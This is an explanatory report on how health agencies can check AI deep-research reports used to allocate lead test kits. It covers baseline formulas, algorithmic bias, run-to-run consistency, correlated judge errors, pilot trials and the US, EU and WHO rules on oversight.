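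The department wants to find as many affected children as possible, so its formula needs only lead prevalence. A formula with several measures needs more care. Afane and colleagues give two different rules for the weights in their Priority Score, and the score ranks neighbourhoods but does not determine how many kits each should get. As a simple safeguard, two employees can compute the baseline separately and compare their lists.

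Some departments already have the counts. For example, Afane and Chen note that a 2004 New York City law requires the health department to report its progress in reducing children's blood lead levels. If the data are in order, an analyst might need half a day for the first baseline and much less for later ones.

| District | Tests last year | Elevated results | Per 1,000 tests | Baseline allocation | Model's allocation |
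|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 250 | 250 |
| Hillview | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 250 | Not mentioned |
| Riverside | 1,500 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 250 |
| Eastside | 6,000 | 90 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The two allocations agree on Harbour, but the report assigns the other 250 tests to Riverside and omits Hillview. A news article about Riverside's old housing would be a poor reason for this, because it has no figures for Hillview. If housing age matters, the department should add it to the formula for all four districts and recompute the ranking. A better reason would be a laboratory notice that a faulty batch of tests had inflated Hillview's results.

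Staff can also ask the model why it left Hillview out. Its answer will be newly generated text and may not describe how it produced the ranking, so staff should judge the explanation by the source it cites.

A department that records the type of each fault can see which mistakes recur. In *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 34 earlier works and 700 real examples of data-based claims and charts to develop categories for such faults. The categories are data, analysis, visual encoding, text, reasoning and interpretation. An outdated rate for Harbour would be a data problem, and ranking districts by total cases would be an analysis problem.

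### What a wrong allocation costs

If untested children resemble those already tested, 250 tests would find 10 affected children in Hillview (250 × 40/1,000) or 5 in Riverside (250 × 20/1,000). If the city followed the report, it would therefore find about 20 affected children instead of 25.

Untested children may differ from tested ones, though. Doctors in Hillview may have tested most of the children in old, run-down homes, which would leave mainly low-risk children untested. Riverside's clinics may have tested mostly children from families who go for regular check-ups, and missed those at higher risk. The table shows how these possibilities change the result.

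| Assumption | Hillview's untested children (per 1,000) | Riverside's untested children (per 1,000) | Effect of moving 250 tests to Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as tested children | 40 | 20 | 5 fewer detections |
| Hillview has already tested its high-risk children | 20 | 20 | No change |
| Riverside has also missed its high-risk children | 20 | 30 | 2.5 more detections |

The department's records can't show which row is true, because they cover only children who had a test. Staff could look for clues in other data, such as the age of the homes where untested children live.

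The answer also changes if the department wants to raise coverage, the share of children tested, in the least-tested district. Suppose Hillview has tested half of its children and Riverside only a quarter, the lowest share in the city. Then the model's allocation to Riverside would be right. Citywide coverage would be the same either way, since 250 tests reach 250 children in either district. The department would accept about five fewer detections in return for more equal coverage, and it could tell the public so.

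### Asking for a recommendation or for code

A department can ask a model to recommend an allocation, or to write a program that ranks the rows of the department's own table by a stated formula. If the model makes the recommendation, it finds the figures, weighs them and writes the ranking, and a second run may produce a different ranking. A program gives the same ranking every time it runs on the same table, and staff can read the program, correct it and reuse it next year. They may not need to share the data with the model, since it can write the program from the column names.

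The program can still be wrong. It might divide cases by the number of children instead of the number of tests, or drop every district with a blank cell. Staff can catch many such errors by comparing its results for a few districts with their own hand calculations, and by checking that every district appears in the output, such as all 77 community areas in Chicago.

Research on related tasks supports keeping the data fixed. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested how well models organise research papers into categories, running each model three times. Scores barely changed between runs when the models were given the papers, but varied more in deep research mode, when the models had to find the papers themselves. Consistent scores can still be low, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 29% and 27% on two measures with the papers supplied.

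The difficulty of the program matters too. *ORAgentBench* (2026) covers operations research, which uses calculation to plan activities such as schedules and deliveries. The agent it tested in repeated runs did much worse on medium and hard tasks than on easy ones. Sorting districts by a formula is easy, but a program that also plans nurses' routes and clinic hours would need a specialist to check it.

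Asking the model for code is a better way to produce the ranking itself. Deep research is more useful for finding information the table lacks, such as a recent demolition programme or a known fault in the test data. Staff can then decide whether to change the data or the formula.

### When the baseline is wrong

An accurate calculation can rank people by the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm, not a language model, that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, and the health systems treated high costs as a sign of high need.

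The researchers examined records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The programme automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The problem was that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than other patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because of unequal access to care. When the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

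Human review corrected little of this. Doctors could also consider enrolling patients with scores above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have made it 26.9%.

Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

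A lead-testing baseline that ranked districts by recorded cases would favour heavily tested Eastside, much as the algorithm favoured patients who had received more care. A model's report that put Harbour first would then look wrong even if it were right. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question that an agency could adapt: is the predicted outcome an appropriate stand-in for people's health needs?

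Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with separate measures of health, such as blood pressure and blood sugar. A health department could likewise compare its baseline with data that do not depend on who has had a lead test, such as housing inspections. A low-ranked district with many reports of peeling paint would be worth re-examining.

### Repeated runs

An agency can run the same request several times to check whether a ranking is stable. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models rank need, using assessments of people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. The rankings differed greatly between runs, between models, and from the scoring systems that the city's services used.

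A later paper from the same team describes two tests of a ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) have a model compare people or cases two at a time, then combine its answers into a ranking. The first test counts contradictions within a run. If the model puts Harbour above Hillview, Hillview above Riverside, and Riverside above Harbour, no ranking can fit all three answers. The coefficient of consistency is:

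ζ = 1 − (number of contradictory triples ÷ largest possible number)

With four districts, there can be at most two contradictions, so one contradiction gives a score of 0.5 and none gives a score of 1.

The second test, Kendall's τ, compares rankings from two runs. τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Four districts make six pairs, so if two runs differ only in the order of Hillview and Riverside, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

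A model can do well on one test and poorly on the other. On data from homelessness services and emergency departments, Llama had the fewest contradictions, but Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs. Neither test can detect a model that makes the same mistake every time.

Whole reports can vary even more than rankings. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. They measured overlap as the number of items two reports shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The typical overlap was 0.12 for the organisations, products and other things named, and just over 0.01 for citations. With that citation overlap, two reports with 79 sources each would share one or two.

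This came from one question and one product, and different web pages can support the same claim. Overlap was also higher for categories with few possible members, such as countries, so reports on a city's districts might agree more often. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) found that answers from a company's search system usually kept a similar meaning when the wording changed. Even so, the system answered substantially more questions correctly at least once than it answered correctly every time.

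Even when a model is given the data, repeated runs can reach different conclusions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three leading models judged whether simulated financial data contained a predictable pattern. Three runs of the same model on the same data all agreed in 70% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the data. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, all three runs agreed in 45% of cases when there was no pattern and 15% when there was a weak one.

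Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness in its choice of words, may not make its answers much more consistent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 task attempts by AI agents and found that success rates still varied between runs at a temperature of zero.

Repeated runs need little staff time. The lead study's slowest tool took an average of 23 minutes, so five runs would take about two hours, and staff could do other work in the meantime. Comparing the five lists of districts might take another 15 minutes. If Hillview appears in only two lists, the department should not rely on any single one. But agreement is weak evidence that the lists are right, since all five configurations in the lead study left West Englewood out of their top three.

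### A second model as a checker

A second model helps check a report only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. More accurate models may therefore catch fewer of one another's errors than their individual scores suggest.

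Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten models that judged other models' answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Even a fairly modest correlation between the judges' errors made ten judges only as informative as three or four independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another until the researchers accounted for these shared errors.

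Choosing a different kind of model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with software built for scoring and found that the two tended to make errors on the same cases. The language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors, even at higher effort settings.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the checkers on a small set of examples with trusted answers. A health department could use 50 statements from old reports that its staff have checked. Preparing them would take about four hours at five minutes each, and staff could reuse them for each new checker. The checker should also receive the department's table. If it searches the same websites as the first model, it may find the same old article, as the checking agent in Zhu and colleagues' tests could find the planted documents again.

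### Checking claims one by one

Checking a report claim by claim finds false and outdated figures, but it takes time. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the average number of checkable statements per report ranged from 25 for DeepSeek to 87 for Gemini. At five minutes per statement, an employee would need about two hours to check the average DeepSeek report and more than seven to check the average Gemini report.

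Software can check a report first. In the same tests, it labelled an average of about 11 of the 46 statements in OpenAI's reports as wrong or impossible to confirm. An employee could check those in just under an hour, but would miss any false statements that the software had labelled as right.

For an allocation decision, it makes sense to start by checking the figures that determine the ranking. These are the numbers of tests and elevated results in each of the four districts, and checking all eight would take about 40 minutes. Statements about the history of lead paint can wait. Even a perfect check of the report's claims would not reveal that Hillview was missing, so checking them cannot replace the baseline.

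### Pilot trials

In a pilot, the department sends out some of the tests first and uses the results to decide where the rest should go. No study seems to have done this with a model's allocation of health resources, but a calculation shows what a pilot could reveal.

A small pilot is a poor way to compare lead rates, because elevated results are rare. If the department sent 250 tests to Hillview and 250 to Riverside, Riverside would have at least as many elevated results as Hillview about one time in eight by chance, even though its true rate was half as high. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the department would need about 1,140 tests in each district, but it has only 500 in total.

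A pilot is better at showing whether people use the tests. Suppose clinics in Hillview use 20 of their first 50 kits, while Riverside's use 45 of 50. For every 1,000 kits sent, the department could expect about 16 detections in Hillview (40% of 40) and 18 in Riverside (90% of 20). Riverside would then be the slightly better choice, unless the department could help Hillview's clinics use more kits.

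Pilots can also test whether help goes to the people who will benefit from it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, but whether they do is a separate causal question. Finding a child with elevated lead helps little if nobody then removes the source, so staff should record what happens after each test. This takes weeks of follow-up, but the test kits are not wasted, because each one still tests a child.

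### Deciding whether to use a model at all

These checks apply to a single report. For the earlier decision about whether to adopt a tool, *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists risks with questions for discussion.

The list comes from the focus groups described earlier, in which public health professionals and members of the public discussed vaccines, opioid use disorder or partner violence. The 90-minute sessions took place online, with professionals and the public in separate groups. After seeing models answer two questions on their topic, participants listed possible harms to individuals, relationships, communities and society. The researchers coded the transcripts and notes, and grouped the results into 11 risks under four headings. The questions in the table are shortened versions of the researchers' questions.

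| Area | Risks | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Poor support; reinforced biases; new barriers to seeking help | Which kinds of low-quality information are most common and most dangerous for this use? |
| Human-centred care | Less trust in health workers; missed chances to offer help; impersonal care | What are the tool's limitations compared with health professionals? |
| Information | Lower overall quality; weaker critical thinking; unequal access | Could the tool create a false impression of authority? |
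| Accountability | Unclear rules and standards; loss of privacy | Which existing evaluation methods in health could test this tool? |

One participant, a public health director, said she did not know enough about the technology to ask the right questions or judge its effects. The tool is meant to help people in her position by giving health staff and software developers a shared vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a prompt for reflection, "not as a checklist for compliance", and say that an agency should first ask whether a task suits a language model at all.

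The tool has clear limits for allocation decisions. The focus groups discussed people looking for health information, not officials distributing supplies, and all the participants were in the US. None of the 11 risks is specifically about sending resources to the wrong place. The researchers also did not test whether agencies that use the questions make better decisions. A department planning to use a model to help allocate lead tests would need to add its own questions, such as who will compute the baseline and who can reject the model's ranking.

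## What do current rules require of health agencies?

The main US federal AI rule applies only to federal agencies, so a city health department breaks no federal AI rule by letting a model's report guide its lead testing. Federal health officials must test and monitor a tool if its output is a "principal basis" for an important decision, but their own department decides whether a tool meets that standard. The European Union's human oversight duties do not apply until December 2027, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance is voluntary.

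### The US federal memorandum

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how US federal agencies use AI, currently in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. The memorandum binds HHS and CDC but not states or cities, and its definition of an agency explicitly excludes the District of Columbia's government. It therefore covers none of the three cities' health departments in the lead study.

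The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several listed interests, including human health and safety, and access to critical government resources or services. For these uses, an agency must follow seven minimum practices. The right-hand column shows what each might mean for a tool that ranks places for lead tests.

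| Practice | Possible application to lead tests |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run the tool on past years and compare its rankings with test results |
| Impact assessment | Compare the expected benefit with the current method, have an uninvolved employee review the assessment, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check the rankings again when the company changes the model |
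| Staff training | Teach staff how to interpret this tool's rankings |
| Human oversight | Make someone responsible for stopping a bad ranking |
| Appeals | Give affected people a human review, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let staff and the public comment on the tool |

An agency can do the testing without the model's code by sending the tool questions and studying the answers. This method would work for a commercial deep research product.

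An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver to OMB. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though they must still follow the practices where practicable.

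The memorandum sets no fines and gives the public no rights, so a resident cannot sue an agency merely for skipping the tests. A court can still review the resulting decision under other laws, as one did with the HHS grant policy.

### A report pasted into an allocation memo

Suppose a federal health official has 10,000 lead test kits to divide among 20 cities. The official asks a deep research tool where to send the kits and pastes its ranked list into an allocation memo, which a director signs. The choice could significantly affect children's health, so the classification depends on whether the list was a principal basis for the decision.

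Under memorandum M-25-21, a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so it can qualify even if the director signs off. But a footnote excludes AI that contributes to a decision without being a principal basis for it, and the memorandum does not define "principal basis".

The closest official interpretation concerns hiring. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the work. OPM also said that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, and that the exemption applies because the official's own review gives the decision a separate justification, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

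OPM's advice does not govern health supplies, but applying the same test to the 10,000 kits would give different answers depending on what the official did:

- If the official copied the list and the director signed it, the use is probably high-impact, because nobody reviewed the data or the reasoning.
- If the official checked every citation but not the order of the cities, the answer is unclear. A report that put Eastside ahead of Harbour would pass this check.
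- If the official first ranked the cities from surveillance data and used the report only for background, the use is probably not high-impact.

M-25-21 lists types of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and an official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing. The list includes the allocation of care under public insurance but not the distribution of tests to cities. An official distributing tests could therefore treat the pasted report as ordinary office work, without considering whether the use is high-impact or writing anything down.

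The federal inventory of AI uses might not show it either. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common uses, such as drafting documents and briefings, in a single entry. Agencies must list high-impact uses individually, but only after someone has recognised them as high-impact.

The pasted report would probably have to be kept as a federal record. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* treats AI output as a likely record if an agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. Relying on the output in a decision strengthens the case. But using a chatbot does not by itself create a record, as Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, so the official's question to the tool might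 never become one if nobody saved or shared it. Agencies may also destroy some intermediate records once the final version exists, so an investigator could find the signed memo but not the request that produced its ranking.

### How HHS has applied the rules

In its December 2025 AI strategy, HHS promises clear roles, full inventories and open risk management, and plans to give staff more AI tools. One aim is to use AI for decision support in public health surveillance, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). CDC's *AI Strategy* includes plans to test and, where appropriate, deploy agentic systems, which include deep research tools.

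HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) makes a board led by the deputy secretary responsible for major AI decisions. The board meets at least twice a year, so it is unlikely to see an individual allocation memo. The plan also commits HHS to stopping the use of any high-impact tool that did not meet the minimum practices by 3 April 2026.

That commitment covers very few tools. HHS reported more AI uses than any other department but classed only two as high-impact, neither at CDC. The table combines counts from Government Executive (2026) with shares from FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* and *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

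| Department or agency | AI uses reported for 2025 | High-impact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HHS | 447 | 0.4 |
| NASA | 425 | 0.2 |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 59 |
| Justice | 314 | 36 |
| All reporting agencies | about 3,600 | 12 |

Much of HHS's AI use is office work or research, so a low share of high-impact uses does not prove that it misclassified anything. NASA attributes its low share to research too. But HHS presumed another 13 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the published justifications were only two sentences long.

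In one inventory entry that resembles the test kit case, HHS plans to have generative AI read essays from health scholarship applicants and "do the first cut at scoring". The 2024 inventory marked this use as affecting people's rights or safety, categories that "high-impact" has since replaced. The 2025 inventory marks it as neither high-impact nor presumed high-impact. If HHS does not count a tool that scores individual scholarship applicants as high-impact, it seems unlikely to count a report that ranks cities for test kits.

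HHS had not posted an updated inventory when the April deadline passed and did not answer FedScoop's questions, according to the outlet's article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. HHS may have had no high-impact tools to stop using, because its existing inventory listed both as not yet deployed.

Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, so the practices were no longer required for them. These reports show whether agencies completed the practices, but not whether the practices prevented any bad decisions.

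### The EU AI Act and the WHO guidance

The EU AI Act binds companies that supply AI systems in the EU and organisations that use them, including public health agencies. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to automation bias, particularly when the system recommends decisions
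- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Other articles require suppliers to test high-risk systems and manage their risks. An agency that uses such a system must monitor it and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

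These duties do not yet apply to the uses on the Act's main high-risk list. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law published on 24 July (Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Even then, the pasted report would probably fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether individuals qualify for essential services, including healthcare, and systems that prioritise emergency patients. Ranking cities or districts for test kits does neither. Using the tool to decide which families qualify for free nursing visits would probably be on the list, although the Act exempts some preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. An agency that uses a general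 chatbot for a high-risk purpose could also take on the supplier's heavier duties.

In January 2024, WHO first issued its guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance has more than 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and healthcare providers. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models for use in health, and that they require independent audits and impact assessments after a model is released for wide use.

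WHO guidance warns that automation bias can lead people to overlook errors or improperly leave difficult choices to a model, and this warning fits the pasted report well. Governments face no penalty for ignoring the guidance, which focuses on clinical care, patients' own use, paperwork, education and research, and has no category for allocating supplies.

### State and local health departments

CDC's principles for generative AI are also voluntary for state and local agencies, and CDC describes them as "not requirements." They include naming a person accountable for the final product and disclosing AI use in significant internal documents. For deep research, CDC recommends saving the prompts, which would preserve the request missing from the investigator's file.

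New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on algorithmic tools they use in decisions that materially affect the public. The law's definition includes tools that determine what resources go to particular groups, so it seems to cover a model used to rank neighbourhoods for lead tests. Agencies have to disclose a tool only after they have used it, and the law does not require them to test it first.

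Many local departments have no written AI policy of their own, as the Ohio survey found.

### How strict should the rules be?

The argument for light rules is strongest for small departments. A department with two analysts may need a model's help more than CDC does, but it would find a full impact assessment much harder to complete. Similarly, Langevin (2026) argues in *Who Governs Government AI?* that M-25-21 leaves federal agencies to build their own safeguards, which those with fewer staff may struggle to do. OPM's chief information officer has complained that "overly cautious" agencies treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

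Delay can harm people too. In the earlier example with four districts, the model's flawed allocation would still find most of the affected children that the best allocation would find. If an assessment took three months and no tests went out in the meantime, all of those children would go undiagnosed for three more months. Following the flawed allocation at once could be better than waiting.

As a third option, the department could rank the districts from its own data in about half a day and send out the tests without using a model. The harm from delay is a good reason to spare a small department a long assessment, but it doesn't justify failing to check a model's output against the department's own figures.

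Staff shortages also complicate the case for light rules. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He proposed giving AI agents minimal access and continuously monitoring the networks and tools. Those controls could stop an agent from damaging a computer system, but they would not reveal that a report had left out a district. CDC, by contrast, advises against adopting generative AI where nobody has time to review its output.

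The main argument for strict rules is that the people harmed by a bad allocation are unlikely to find out. A family refused a benefit usually receives a letter and can appeal, but a family in Hillview, the district the model's report omitted, would receive no notice and have no reason to suspect that its clinic should have received more tests. The appeals that M-25-21 requires are of little use to people who do not know that AI affected them. Langevin notes that the memorandum also dropped an earlier requirement for plain-language public notice and only encourages agencies to consult the public.

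Review by agency staff is an imperfect safeguard, since trained people in experiments often followed wrong advice. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether AI was a principal basis for a decision. She considers it much easier to ask whether AI was used in the decision at all.

Friedler's question would cover the pasted report, but also a huge number of routine briefings, because more than three-quarters of large federal agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Applying all seven practices to every briefing would be unworkable and might lead staff not to mention that they had used a model.

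A narrower rule could apply to any memo that divides a fixed supply of money, tests or staff. The official writing it would have to disclose any use of a model, keep the prompt and the model's report, and attach a baseline ranking from verified data. Nobody would have to decide whether the model's output was a principal basis for the decision. Agencies could reserve the full assessment for tools they use repeatedly for such decisions, since the testing would then serve many allocations.
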